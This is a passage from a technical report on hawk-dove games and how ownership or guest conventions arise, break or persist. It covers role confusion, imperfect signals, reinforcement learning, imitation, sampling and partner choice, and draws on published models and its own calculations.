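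To see how often respect would evolve, Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risk and inspection rate. Each population started with everyone fighting. Everyone kept fighting in 398 cases, full or partial respect evolved in 592, and the guest convention evolved in ten. In those ten cases, owners' mortality from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters. The results suggest that a population that starts with everyone fighting rarely reaches the guest convention, but the figures depend on the range of values sampled, so they don't estimate how common respect should be in nature.

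The guest convention is still stable whenever full or partial respect is, so a population that somehow adopted it could keep it. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* argues that because hawk-dove is symmetric, it cannot explain why this convention is nearly absent in nature unless owners and intruders differ in some other way, such as how much they value the property. That is true when the game's payoffs are fixed. Kokko and colleagues show how owners and intruders can come to behave differently without assuming that they differ in strength or in how much they value the property, but their explanation depends on where evolution starts.

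In one of Kokko and colleagues' examples, unequal strength helps the ownership convention. Floaters challenge in about 40% of encounters when all animals are equally strong, but in only about 23% when half are born strong and always beat the weak. In the second case, 94% of owners are strong, compared with 48% of floaters, so a floater can infer that an owner will probably be hard to beat. In the earlier ranked model, where hidden bullies weakened the convention, individuals became hosts or visitors regardless of strength, so they could infer nothing about an opponent from its role.

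### Unclear roles

Two followers can also fight by mistake if each believes it holds the aggressive role. Suppose each independently misreads its role with probability e. A follower that believes it holds the aggressive role is right with probability 1 − e, and then the other follower fights with probability e. It is wrong with probability e, and then the other follower fights with probability 1 − e. The total probability that the other follower fights is therefore 2e(1 − e).

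With a share x of unconditional hawks and no unconditional doves, the total chance of meeting a hawk is

x + (1 − x)2e(1 − e).

Claiming is worthwhile as long as the overall chance that an opponent fights is below p*. At p* = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the chance that another follower fights is 0.18, so the largest tolerable share of hawks is (0.5 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 39%. With clear roles, that share would be 50%.

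| Chance e of misreading a role | Tolerable hawks at p* = 0.5 | Tolerable hawks at p* = 0.4 | Tolerable hawks at p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 34% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 12% | none |
| 0.3 | 14% | none | none |

Confusion about roles undermines a convention more easily when fights are more harmful. At p* = 0.2, where V = 4 and C = 20, followers should stop claiming once they misread their roles about 11% of the time, even if nobody always fights. An observer who saw the resulting fights might wrongly conclude that the population contained unconditional hawks.

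Misreading also undermines the yielding role, because a follower who thinks it should give way will sometimes face another who thinks the same. At p* = 0.5, the tolerable share of unconditional doves also falls to 39% if there are no unconditional hawks. Misreading does harm only when the two followers disagree about who should yield. If both misread their roles, they swap them, and one still gives way to the other.

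### When only intruders are confused

Mistakes about ownership are often one-sided. An intruder that finds a territory while its owner is briefly away may believe the territory is its own, while the returning owner still knows who owns it. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) models this by letting an intruder mistake itself for the owner with probability θ. In the model, this confusion could widen the conditions under which the ownership convention is stable, in both single and repeated contests.

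In the repeated version, animals search for sites, fight over them and may be injured even when they win. An injured owner surrenders to any intruder that attacks, and an injured animal without a site can no longer search for one. Animals that finish as uninjured owners get the highest payoff, injured owners get less, and animals without a site get zero. When there was no confusion, the ownership convention evolved in such a game only if owners were inherently more likely to win fights, but confusion allowed it to evolve without that advantage.

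This protective effect does not carry over to a single contest with the fixed payoffs used here. In that case, according to an original calculation, one-sided confusion weakens both conventions, but unequally. The ownership convention holds while θ is below p*/(2 − p*), and the guest convention holds while θ is below (1 − p*)/(1 + p*).

| Payoffs | p* | Ownership convention holds while θ is below | Guest convention holds while θ is below |
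|---|---|---|---|
| V = 4, C = 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| V = 4, C = 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| V = 4, C = 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Under the ownership convention, a confused intruder fights an owner who fights back. Under the guest convention, a confused intruder and the owner both give way, so owners meet fewer hawks and have less reason to yield. The extra fights matter more as C rises relative to V, so in this simple game one-sided confusion favours the ownership convention only when V is more than half of C. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues concluded that confusion does not completely explain why the guest convention is so rare in nature.

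### Obeying an imperfect signal

People can base a convention on almost any event they both observe, provided they interpret it compatibly. In Neuroscience News' *How superstitions spread*, the biologist Erol Akçay imagines a cyclist who approaches a junction, sees a black cat and takes it as a sign to stop. The cat has nothing to do with traffic, but following the rule can still benefit the cyclist if other cyclists have matching superstitions about cats.

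*Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) models how such rules spread. Each norm prescribes an action after an event and describes what others will do. People who hold the norm follow it only if the action looks worthwhile given that description, and they copy the beliefs of people who do well. A norm can be evolutionarily stable only if it is consistent, meaning that its prescriptions are best responses when others act on the same norm. A traffic light that shows one driver red and the other green easily meets this requirement, but a less reliable signal may not.

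*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) calculates how unreliable a signal can be in the game of chicken before obeying it stops being rational. Two drivers each choose to stop (dove) or go (hawk). Each gets 0 if both go and crash, and B if both stop. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets B + L. L is therefore the gain from going instead of stopping when the other driver stops, and the hawk threshold is L/(1 + L).

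Let g be the probability that the signal tells both drivers to go, and b the combined probability that it gives both the same instruction. If everyone else obeys, obeying "go" pays when

b < 1 − 2g/L,

and obeying "stop" pays when

b < (1 + 2gL)/(1 + 2L).

Both conditions come from the hawk threshold. A driver told to go should go only if the chance that the other driver was told to go is below L/(1 + L), and a driver told to stop should stop only if that chance is above L/(1 + L). Misread roles are a special case, in which g is e(1 − e) and b is twice that.

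Puelma Touzel uses B = 3 and L = 0.5, which gives Aumann's Chicken with every payoff halved and a hawk threshold of one third. If the signal never shows "go" to both drivers, obeying it is rational as long as it shows "stop" to both in no more than half of all encounters. At that limit drivers average 2.63. They would average 2.25 with a signal that always gave them opposite instructions, and 2.33 without a signal. As with the "good" recommendations in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, a signal that sometimes stops both drivers can be better than one that always stops exactly one.

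The opposite error, telling both drivers to go, is harmful and limits how many unconditional hawks the convention can withstand. If the signal never tells both drivers to stop, obeying "go" is rational only while it tells both to go in less than a fifth of encounters. If it does so in a tenth, a driver told to go has an 18% chance of facing another who was told the same. By the same method as for misread roles, the tolerable share of unconditional hawks is then 19%, compared with 33% under a perfect signal.

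Puelma Touzel also simulated how norms spread under the replicator dynamics, using signals that never had both drivers go. When both drivers got a stop signal in half of encounters, populations almost always came to obey the signals. When this happened in only a fifth of encounters, a substantial share of starting points led to a norm of doing the opposite. Drivers who follow that norm crash whenever both get a stop signal, so it is harder for the norm to take hold when this happens more often.

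## Learning near the threshold

The conditions given so far for following a convention assume that individuals know how often their opponents fight. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, individuals don't know this and have to learn from their own payoffs, as most people and animals do. This makes little difference far from the threshold, but close to it, the way individuals learn can determine whether the convention survives. Under some learning rules, the threshold disappears.

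### How the simulated individuals learn

The simulations use a rule named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. Under *Roth-Erev reinforcement learning*, an individual takes an action more often the more it has earned from that action. It needs no information about anyone else's payoffs and no beliefs about what others will do. The rule comes from an earlier model of equally strong individuals, which Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, used to study how conventions arise. It works as follows:

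1. Every individual has four weights: hawk as host, dove as host, hawk as visitor and dove as visitor. All four start at 1.
2. In a contest, the individual uses only the two weights for its current role. It picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of their total.
3. Occasionally it trembles, which means that it ignores the weights and picks hawk or dove with equal probability.
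4. After the contest, both weights for that role shrink by 1%, which represents forgetting. The individual then adds its payoff to the weight of the action it took.

If wH and wD are the two weights and ε is the chance of a tremble, the chance of playing hawk is

(1 − ε) × wH/(wH + wD) + ε/2.

Suppose a visitor has a weight of 30 for hawk and 20 for dove, and trembles 1% of the time. It plays hawk with probability 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.005, or 59.9%. If it plays hawk and the host gives way, the visitor gets 1. Its weight for hawk then becomes 0.99 × 30 + 1 = 30.7, its weight for dove becomes 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and its chance of playing hawk next time rises to 60.7%.

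If the host had fought back, the visitor would have got 0. Both weights would have shrunk by 1%, leaving the visitor's chance of playing hawk unchanged. Losing a fight therefore does not directly make a learner less likely to play hawk. That chance falls only when the learner plays dove and earns something. For example, if the visitor had played dove against a hawk and got 0.4, its chance of playing hawk would have fallen to 59.4%.

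Early experiences matter much more than later ones because the weights start small. A first successful claim raises the chance of playing hawk from 50% to about 67%. Individuals also forget gradually. A payoff loses half its influence after 69 more contests in the same role, so behaviour mostly reflects the last hundred or so.

Forgetting can also keep an individual from returning to an action that has become the better one. An unused action loses more than 99% of its weight in 500 contests, so the individual would rarely try it again and discover the change. In 2018, Foley and colleagues found that forgetting without trembles could leave populations stuck in complicated mixtures of behaviour. Trembles at a rate of 0.001 or 0.01 kept individuals trying both actions, and most populations then settled near a convention. The calculations below use a rate of 0.01.

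### Why learning is harder near the threshold

The average effect of this rule resembles the replicator dynamics. Let q be hawk's share of the two weights in a role, and W their total. Leaving trembles aside, an original derivation gives the expected change in q after one contest as approximately

q(1 − q) × (gain from playing hawk) / W.

With the running payoffs, the gain from claiming in the aggressive role is 0.8(0.5 − x), where x is the share of unconditional hawks. The incentive to claim therefore weakens steadily as x approaches one half, where it disappears.

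The size of the random changes hardly falls, because meeting a hawk is still a matter of chance, and the outcome is close to its most variable when half of all opponents fight. Suppose someone tried each action the same number of times and then chose the one with the higher average payoff. To be about 98% sure of choosing correctly, they would need roughly 34 tries of each action when hawks make up 30% of the population, and roughly 640 when they make up 45%. A learner that remembers only about a hundred contests cannot collect the larger sample, however long it lives.

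How far behaviour departs from the best response also depends on the learning rule. One standard description of imperfect choice is the *logit rule*, under which the chance of playing hawk is

1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gain)).

The sensitivity λ measures how strongly a difference in payoff affects the choice. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and when λ is large they almost always choose the better action. The next table compares choices at λ = 10, a value picked for illustration, with Roth-Erev learning. The Roth-Erev percentages are the values at which expected additions to the weights balance expected forgetting, and individual learners can be far from them.

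| Share of unconditional hawks, x | Gain from claiming | Contests for Roth-Erev claims to rise from 50% to 90%, without trembles | How often a Roth-Erev learner claims | How often a logit chooser claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | about 560 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | about 900 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.45 | 0.04 | about 3,000 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | never | 50% | 50% |

Under both rules, the rate of claiming crosses 50% at the threshold. A logit chooser responds only to the current gain, so its claims decline gradually. Under Roth-Erev learning, a slightly better action is used more often, so it builds up weight faster and crowds out the other. Claims therefore stay common until the gain is very small, then fall steeply.

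Roth-Erev learning also depends on features of the payoffs that don't affect the best response. Adding 1 to all four payoffs leaves the threshold at one half and every gain unchanged, but it makes a gain of 0.04 a smaller fraction of what a learner earns. At x = 0.45, this would reduce claims from 94% to 84%.

A mistake near the threshold only slightly lowers the payoff of the person who makes it, but it can affect others by changing how often they meet a hawk. The logit percentages in the table assume that followers in the yielding role never fight. If these followers also choose by the logit rule, they will sometimes fight, and claimants will meet more hawks than x alone implies.

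An original calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose committed hawks make up 40% of the population and everyone else uses the logit rule with λ = 10. If these others claim half the time in the aggressive role, a player in the yielding role meets a hawk with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Giving way then has an expected payoff 0.16 higher than fighting, but the player still fights about 17% of the time. A claimant therefore meets a hawk with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17, or almost exactly one half. At one half, claiming and giving way have equal expected payoffs, so players claim half the time. Imperfect choice has lowered the share of committed hawks at which claims fall to half from 50% to 40%. With λ = 20, that share would be 49%.

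Animals face the same difficulty when they are learning about their own strength. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins model contests in which some animals start without knowing their chance of beating a particular opponent. These animals can learn it only by fighting, and revise their estimate after each win or loss using Bayes' rule. The paper compares many ways of using such estimates in simulated contests of 1,000 rounds. The strategies that were hardest to displace fought in every round at first and changed their behavior only if they lost too often. Strategies that began with an unbiased estimate and simply acted on its average did worse than most other learning strategies, because one early loss could make a strong animal give up too soon.

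Animals fought for longer when their true chance of winning was close to a value at which their best behaviour changed. In one version, the resource is worth 1, a fight reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 1.2, and the critical chance is one half. By the same arithmetic as before, an animal that won 70% of the time would need about 20 fights to be 98% sure that it was the stronger, and one that won 55% of the time would need about 400. Closely matched animals therefore need the most fights to find out which is stronger, even though the difference between them is small.

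### Why the simulated convention breaks early

In the ranked model, individuals have to learn both how often opponents fight and how likely they are to win. The calculated threshold for a group of 20 is f = 0.76, but the convention broke down near 0.7 in Foley and colleagues' simulations. Foley and colleagues note in their supplement that learning affects whether conventions collapse close to the threshold, but they don't explain how.

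The number of bullies rises in steps, which helps locate the gain at which the convention breaks. The ninth individual becomes a bully at f = 0.69 and the tenth at f = 0.76. A non-bully's gain from claiming is 0.06 just before the ninth bully appears, and only 0.02 from then until the tenth appears, while nine of its 19 possible opponents are bullies. The simulated convention thus breaks at about the point where the gain drops to 0.02. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take more than 2,000 tries of each action. A million rounds would be long enough for slow learning, but forgetting prevents individuals from combining the evidence.

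One possible explanation is that non-bullies sometimes fight out of turn, meaning in the yielding role. If the other ten non-bullies do so with probability t, the chance of meeting a hawk is

(9 + 10t)/19.

This exceeds one half once t exceeds 5%. Claiming would then no longer be the best response, even though the tenth bully had not yet appeared.

Trembles alone are unlikely to produce so many fights. The tremble rate is 0.01 and half of trembles result in hawk, so they add only 0.5%. Individuals ranked just below the bullies could contribute more. At f = 0.7, the individual at rank 10 has an expected payoff of 0.37 from fighting out of turn and 0.40 from giving way, so it could easily learn the wrong action for a while.

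Bullies make mistakes too, which weakens this explanation. Rank 9 earns 0.405 by fighting in the yielding role and 0.400 by giving way, so it has almost no reason to fight consistently. An original estimate using the average Roth-Erev percentages and a tremble rate of 0.01 suggests that mistakes by the ten non-bullies add the equivalent of 0.17 hawks, while mistakes by the nine bullies remove 0.43. The chance of meeting a hawk would then fall from 47% to 46%. Fighting out of turn can explain the early collapse only if non-bullies make many more mistakes than the averages suggest, or if bullies make fewer.

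The starting point may matter more. Everyone begins by playing hawk half the time in both roles, so there is no convention to preserve at first. Hawk then earns 0.5 + 0.5 × R × f, where R is again the chance of outranking an opponent, and dove earns 0.5. At f = 0.7, hawk has an advantage of 0.35R, which is largest for the strongest individual and zero for the weakest. Differences in rank therefore influence learning from the start, whereas the roles have no influence until chance makes hosts behave differently from visitors.

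A population could thus split into hawks and doves by strength before it sorts by role, and such a split is an equilibrium. On this account, 0.7 is roughly the value at which sorting by strength usually happens first. An established convention might survive at higher values.

A different simulation, which starts with an established convention and raises f slowly, could help separate the explanations. The convention should still break near 0.7 if mistakes cause the early collapse, but last until about 0.76 if the starting point causes it.

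### Imitating opponents and beating them

Roth-Erev learners compare the payoffs of their own actions. In the model by Bilancini and colleagues, individuals instead copy opponents who did better, and there is no hawk threshold.

The reason is a property that Bilancini and colleagues call *supremacy*. A strategy is supreme if its user gets more than an opponent using any other strategy. Hawk is supreme over dove because the hawk gets 1 and the dove 0.4 when they meet. Hawk is only weakly supreme over a follower because the two get equal payoffs when they fight.

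If the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoff, the share of a strategy grows at the rate

average payoff of those who use it − average payoff of their opponents.

The replicator dynamics would instead subtract the average payoff of the whole population. A hawk averages 0.5 over the two roles against a follower, and the follower averages 0.2. The ratio of hawks to followers in a population of only these two types therefore grows at a rate of 0.3, whatever their shares. Hawks that start at 5% make up half the population after about 10 units of time, although they earn less on average than followers throughout.

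In the end everyone is a hawk and gets 0. A lone dove would get 0.4 in this population, but each hawk it met would get 1, so no hawk would imitate it and the dove would become a hawk. Bilancini and colleagues also show that meeting one's own kind more often does not help doves under this rule. It only delays the outcome, because doves and hawks meet less often.

The rule is most plausible when people can see only the results of those they deal with. Someone who could also see how other followers were doing would have a reason not to copy the hawk.

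*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) studies a similar property, calling a strategy *insuperable* if no opponent can get a higher payoff than the player who uses it. Hawk is insuperable in hawk-dove however harmful fights are, because a hawk gets the same payoff as another hawk and more than a dove. This can help hawk spread in a small population, where lowering a rival's payoff noticeably lowers the average a player has to beat, but it does not make hawk a good choice for someone who wants a high payoff.

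In one example, the game has no roles, the resource is worth 3 and the injury cost is 10. A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would have one chance in N of eventually taking over a population of N. A single hawk among doves has a better chance than that in populations of up to 13, and a worse chance in larger ones.

Extending the comparison to followers gives an even smaller critical size. Suppose all members of a group play each other equally often, with the running payoffs. An original calculation shows that a follower's average payoff minus a hawk's is

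(0.2N − 0.7)/(N − 1),

regardless of how many hawks there are. Hawks are ahead in groups of two or three, and followers are ahead in groups of four or more. In a group of three with one hawk, for example, the hawk averages 0.50 and the two followers 0.45. The hawk would get 0.70 if it followed the convention too, so it gives up 0.20 in order to stay ahead of the others. If individuals copy whoever is doing best in the group, even a rare hawk can therefore end a convention in a very small group.

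Chalub and Souza acknowledge that evidence on population size and aggression is scarce. Members of a small population are often close relatives, and relatedness tends to reduce aggression, which could hide any effect of population size itself.

### Learning from a few observations

Even people who want the best payoff for themselves can leave a convention if they judge opponents from very few observations. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) models bargaining between members of two large groups, such as house buyers and sellers. A hawk insists on a better price and a dove accepts a worse one. Each group keeps its own role, so a convention means that one group plays hawk and the other plays dove.

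Newcomers occasionally replace some members of each group. Each newcomer observes the actions of a few randomly chosen members of the other group, picks the best response to that sample and keeps to it. If newcomers knew how common each action was in the other group, or if better-paid actions always became more common for some other reason, the groups would reach one of the two conventions from almost any starting point. Small samples can instead keep the groups from settling on either convention.

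In one example, the payoffs hd, dd, dh and hh are 1.25, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the hawk threshold is 25%. Three quarters of newcomers observe one opponent and one quarter observe three. Suppose that nearly all buyers play hawk, and that all sellers play dove except a very small share s who have started to play hawk.

A new buyer who sees even one hawk will play dove, because one hawk in a sample of one or three is more than 25%. Newcomers who observe one seller see a hawk with probability s, and those who observe three do so with a probability of about 3s. Altogether, the share of new buyers who play dove is about

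0.75 × s + 0.25 × 3s = 1.5s.

New sellers are harder to influence. A seller should play hawk only if fewer than 25% of buyers do. A newcomer who sees one dove among three buyers still sees two hawks, and so plays dove. Only newcomers with a sample of one change their behaviour after seeing a dove. If a share 1.5s of buyers play dove, then 0.75 × 1.5s, or 1.125s, of new sellers play hawk. This is larger than the original s, so deviations in each group encourage more deviations in the other, and the convention breaks down.

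This process can begin even when the share of hawks is far below the 25% threshold. A person who observes a single opponent behaves as if all opponents were the same, so someone who observes a hawk acts as if everyone were a hawk, however rare hawks are.

Observing more opponents can make the convention less stable. If the newcomers who observe three opponents observed two instead, each round of this process would multiply the deviations by 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.94, and the convention would recover. A third observation makes a buyer more likely to see a rare hawk, and one hawk in three is still enough to change the buyer's mind. A much larger sample would restore stability because a single hawk would no longer be enough.

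Arigapudi and colleagues report that in the unstable case, both groups end up playing hawk equally often. Solving their equation gives a rate of about 45%, well above the hawk threshold. Everyone then gets an average payoff of about 0.80, whereas under a convention the hawks average 1.25 and the doves 0.75. The group that would have played dove is slightly better off, but the total payoff is about a fifth lower.

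Such mixing requires people to differ in how many opponents they observe. If everyone observes the same number, and that number is at least two, the groups reach a convention from almost any starting point. A minority with small samples can prevent this when the payoffs strongly favour one action. In an example with a hawk threshold of 95%, where 30% of newcomers observe two opponents and 70% observe 50, about 88% of possible starting points lead to the mixed state.

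Newcomers who don't know the payoffs may instead try each action a few times, or watch others do so, and choose the one with the higher average payoff. Arigapudi and colleagues compared this method with observing opponents' actions, using 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes. When newcomers observed actions, the groups reached a convention in 90% of the combinations and the equal mixture in the other 10%. When newcomers observed payoffs, the groups reached a convention in about 50% and the equal mixture in about 40%. In the rest, they either mixed unequally or could reach different outcomes from different starting points. The percentages depend on the combinations chosen, but they indicate that learning from payoffs makes mixing more likely. Newcomers who compare payoffs can be unlucky with either action, whereas those who observe opponents' actions can evaluate both actions against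 the same sample.

### Which group becomes the hawks

Sample size can also determine which of two conventions lasts longer. In the University of Florence working paper *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) consider two groups whose members recall different amounts of the past. Each person draws a random sample of the other group's recent actions and plays the best response to it, but occasionally acts at random by mistake.

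A few mistakes usually have no lasting effect. But if someone's sample contains enough of them, that person's best response changes, and further changes can follow until the groups have swapped actions. When mistakes are very rare, the groups spend almost all their time in the convention that takes more mistakes to overturn.

Suppose members of the blue group recall 20 actions and members of the green group recall 10, with V = 4 and C = 10. The hawk threshold is 40%. If blues play hawk and greens play dove, the convention can end in two ways:

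- Blues mistakenly play dove until greens recall 6 doves out of 10, and greens begin to fight.
- Greens mistakenly play hawk until blues recall 8 hawks out of 20, and blues begin to give way.

Overturning the convention takes at least six mistakes when blues are the hawks, but only four when greens are, because greens give way once they recall 4 hawks out of 10. The convention that favours the blues is therefore more durable.

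With C = 5, the threshold rises to 80% and the advantage is reversed:

| Injury cost C, with V = 4 | Mistakes needed if blues are the hawks | Mistakes needed if greens are the hawks | More durable convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | Blues play hawk |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Greens play hawk |

When fights are very harmful, a few hawks in a sample are enough to make someone give way. When fights do less harm, a few doves are enough to make someone fight. In both cases, people with small samples are the quickest to switch. The paper's general result, apart from some ties caused by rounding, is that the group with the larger sample plays hawk if C is more than twice V and the group with the smaller sample plays hawk if C is less, so a poorer memory can be an advantage.

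This advantage may take a very long time to appear. If mistakes are rare, a person's sample will seldom include several of them. Until one does, the groups keep whichever convention they reached first, even if it is the less durable one.

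## Choosing partners and losing rank: how a convention survives bullies

The hawk threshold applies to the chance of meeting a hawk, which equals the share of hawks among possible opponents only if individuals meet at random. People and animals often have some choice about whom they deal with, and those who avoid hawks may meet few of them even where hawks are common.

Suppose hawks make up a share x of the population, and a visitor is v times as likely to choose any given hawk as any other host. The chance of visiting a hawk is then

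vx / (vx + 1 − x).

Claiming pays as long as this is below p*, which means as long as x is below p*/(p* + v(1 − p*)).

| Relative chance v of choosing a hawk | Tolerable hawks at p* = 0.5 | Tolerable hawks at p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 96% |

This protection works only under the guest convention, where visitors claim. An unconditional hawk breaks that convention at home, so others can avoid it by staying away. Under the ownership convention hosts claim, and the hawk breaks the convention when it visits, so a host who cannot turn visitors away cannot avoid hawks. If everyone makes the same number of visits, hawks make a share x of all visits wherever they go, so one host can receive fewer hawk visits only if another receives more.

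### Learning whom to visit

In Foley and colleagues' 2018 model, individuals learn whom to visit by the same Roth-Erev rule they use to learn whether to play hawk or dove. In a group of 20, each individual has a weight for each of the 19 possible hosts, all starting at 1. Each round, everyone uses these weights to pick one host to visit, then adds the payoff from the visit to that host's weight. Only visitors adjust these weights, because hosts can't control who comes. An individual may host 19 visitors in one round and none in the next.

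A hawk visitor gets nothing from an equally strong host who fights back. If a host never provides a payoff, forgetting reduces that host's weight to 0.1 after about 230 rounds. Meanwhile, the visitor's total weight rises from 19 towards 100 if its other visits each yield a payoff of 1. The visitor's chance of choosing the unrewarding host therefore drops from 5.3% to about 0.1%, ignoring trembles.

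### Why hosts end up giving way

Without partner learning, neither convention had an advantage, but when individuals could learn whom to visit, the guest convention was by far the most common result. Foley and colleagues searched the range of possible hawk-dove payoffs, except values near its edges, and found the same qualitative behaviour in populations of 20 to 2,000.

In Northeastern University's *The evolution of conflict resolution*, Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, illustrates the contest with two friends sharing appetizers at one friend's house until only one appetizer is left. Under the guest convention, the visitor takes it.

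The bias towards guests arises because every visitor, whether hawk or dove, gets more from a dove host. A small original example illustrates this. Suppose one host plays dove 60% of the time and another 40%. A visitor who chose evenly between them would meet a dove half the time and do equally well playing hawk or dove. A visitor who has learned to choose the first host twice as often as the second meets a dove 53% of the time, and earns 0.027 more by playing hawk than by playing dove. As visitors learn to play hawk, hosts learn to play dove, which rewards hawkish visitors even more. Hosts cannot seek out dove visitors, so there is no equally strong pressure towards ownership.

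In many runs, one or a few dove hosts, called hubs, attract most of the visits for a time. A hub learns to give way at home, but it also has to visit someone. If it visits another hub, it can play hawk and get 1, which teaches it the other half of the guest convention. The remaining agents learn the convention too. Even rare visits teach a host who usually fights to play dove, because it gets 0 when it fights a hawk visitor and 0.4 when it gives way. Once all hosts give way, visitors have no reason to prefer the hubs, and visits spread out again.

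Trembles help hubs find each other. In the mixtures that persisted without trembles, some individuals usually followed the guest convention while others always played hawk and visited them.

Foley and colleagues also gave hosts and visitors different payoffs, so that one convention was worth more in total than the other. The bias towards the guest convention kept it common even when it was moderately inefficient. Ownership became the more common convention only when the payoffs strongly favoured playing dove as a visitor or strongly discouraged playing dove as a host.

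### Bullies whom nobody visits

The second model in the 2021 paper adds the fixed ranks described earlier, with the stronger party getting f from a fight. The first bully still appears at f = dh, or 0.4, but the second transition, in which everyone else abandons the convention, does not occur. Foley and colleagues found that most of the population kept to the convention even at the highest values of f, where random meetings had split the population into pure hawks and pure doves.

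Individuals don't see each other's ranks, but they learn from their payoffs which hosts are worth visiting. The strongest individual plays hawk everywhere, and hardly anyone visits it. The others mostly visit hosts they outrank, so most hosts receive stronger visitors and learn to give way. Because these hosts give way, even the weakest individual can play hawk as a visitor, as it can under random meetings.

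When f was 0.4 or higher, the populations in these simulations always settled on the guest convention. Learning whom to visit gives visitors much of the information they would get from seeing ranks, so the ownership convention fails for the same reason as when both parties can see each other's ranks: once f exceeds dh, everyone but the weakest can gain by challenging a weaker owner.

Partner choice also reduces the number of bullies. Under the guest convention a host faces only hawks, so the earlier bully condition, R × f ≥ dh, still applies, with R now the chance that the host outranks a visitor. With random meetings at f = 0.6, rank 7 only just meets this condition. But if it fights, its weaker visitors learn to go elsewhere while stronger ones keep coming. This lowers R, so giving way becomes better than fighting. Only the strongest individual avoids this, because it outranks everyone.

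Foley and colleagues counted an individual as a pure hawk if it was at least 80% likely to play hawk in each role. Pure hawks peaked at around 20% of the population at f = 0.7 and fell to around 15% at f = 0.9. In a group of 20, that is four individuals at f = 0.7 and three at f = 0.9, whereas the calculation for random meetings gives nine bullies at f = 0.7.

The decline at high f comes from the strongest individual's choice of hosts. At f = 0.7, it gets 1 from a host who gives way and 0.7 from one who fights, so it has a reason to avoid other bullies. As f approaches 1, the two payoffs become nearly equal, and it visits bullies as readily as other hosts. With each such visit, a high-ranking host learns that fighting at home earns nothing. Foley and colleagues add that lower-ranking individuals may learn early to avoid these hosts, so an even larger share of the hosts' visitors are ones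 they cannot beat.

Bullies do little harm once visitors have learned to avoid them. Fights then result mainly from trembles, and the average payoff comes close to what it would be if everyone followed the convention.

Low rank even becomes an advantage, because everyone makes one visit per round but low-ranked individuals host more visits and earn something from each. In the hierarchy that forms at high f, each individual visits everyone below it about equally often. This report calculates that the weakest of 20 would then receive about 3.5 visits per round. At 0.4 per visit, plus 1 for its own visit to a dove, it would earn about 2.4 per round. The strongest, with no visitors, would earn at most 1. The simulations at f = 0.6 show the same ordering, with the lowest rank earning the most.

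### How slow partner learning can be

Foley and colleagues tested whether the convention survives when individuals learn whom to visit more slowly than they learn how to behave. To slow partner learning, they multiplied each payoff by a factor before adding it to a partner weight. The convention survived even with a factor of 0.00001. With very slow partner learning at f = 0.7, about 98% of interactions were still between a hawk visitor and a dove host. The convention broke down when the factor was zero, which makes meetings random.

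A recheck of the published rule, done for this report, shows that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The factor shrinks what each visit adds, but the old weights still lose 1% per round, so after about 1,150 rounds the starting weights have also shrunk by a factor of 100,000. From then on the partner weights are small but keep the same proportions as under the normal rule, and only those proportions determine whom an individual visits. The test therefore shows that partner learning can start more than a thousand rounds late in a simulation of a million, but not how slow it can be once it has started.

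Lowering the forgetting rate itself is a better test because it actually makes the old weights last longer. Foley and colleagues did this only in their third model, where ranks change.

### When rank follows payoff

The third model ranks individuals by accumulated payoff and updates the ranking every 1,000 rounds. A popular host can now become strong. Suppose a host has five visitors per round, earns 0.4 from each by playing dove at home, and earns 1 from its own visit. It gets 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3 per round, about twice the 1.4 that an individual with one visitor gets, so it rises in rank.

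Once it outranks its visitors, it earns more per visit by fighting them than by giving way. At f = 0.6 it would earn 5 × 0.6 + 1 = 4 per round. But the visitors now get nothing, so they learn to go elsewhere. That leaves it with only the 1 from its own visit, and others overtake it. When it has become weak enough to lose fights at home, it learns to give way again, attracts visitors and starts to rise.

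The host makes this mistake because a Roth-Erev learner compares what each action earns per visit and ignores the visits it will lose later by fighting. An individual who looked ahead might keep playing dove at home and stay rich, so the cycles depend on short-sighted learning as well as on partner choice.

These cycles appear once f reaches dh. During a cycle, individuals change only how they behave at home and play hawk almost all the time as visitors, so the guest convention persists while individuals take turns breaking it. Over a whole run, each of the 20 individuals spends close to 5% of its time at each rank, and long-run payoffs become equal. In an example run at f = 0.8, individuals could reach the top rank only from the lowest, where they attracted the most visitors. Some individuals moved between these two ranks, while others spent most of their time in the middle.

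The turnover causes fights because visitors can learn that a host has become aggressive only by losing to it. About 11% of interactions are fights, compared with 31% under random meetings. If all other contests pair a hawk with a dove, those figures imply average payoffs of about 0.66 and 0.58, respectively, at f = 0.6, whereas the intact convention would give 0.70.

Cycles are shorter when f is higher, because bullying becomes attractive sooner, and longer when agents forget partners more slowly. With forgetting at a hundredth of its normal rate, cycles outlasted the million rounds in 25% of simulations at f = 0.4, but in only 1% at f = 0.7. Foley and colleagues suggest that such long cycles could explain why the rich often stay rich even where people can, in principle, choose whom they deal with.

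### When giving way earns nothing

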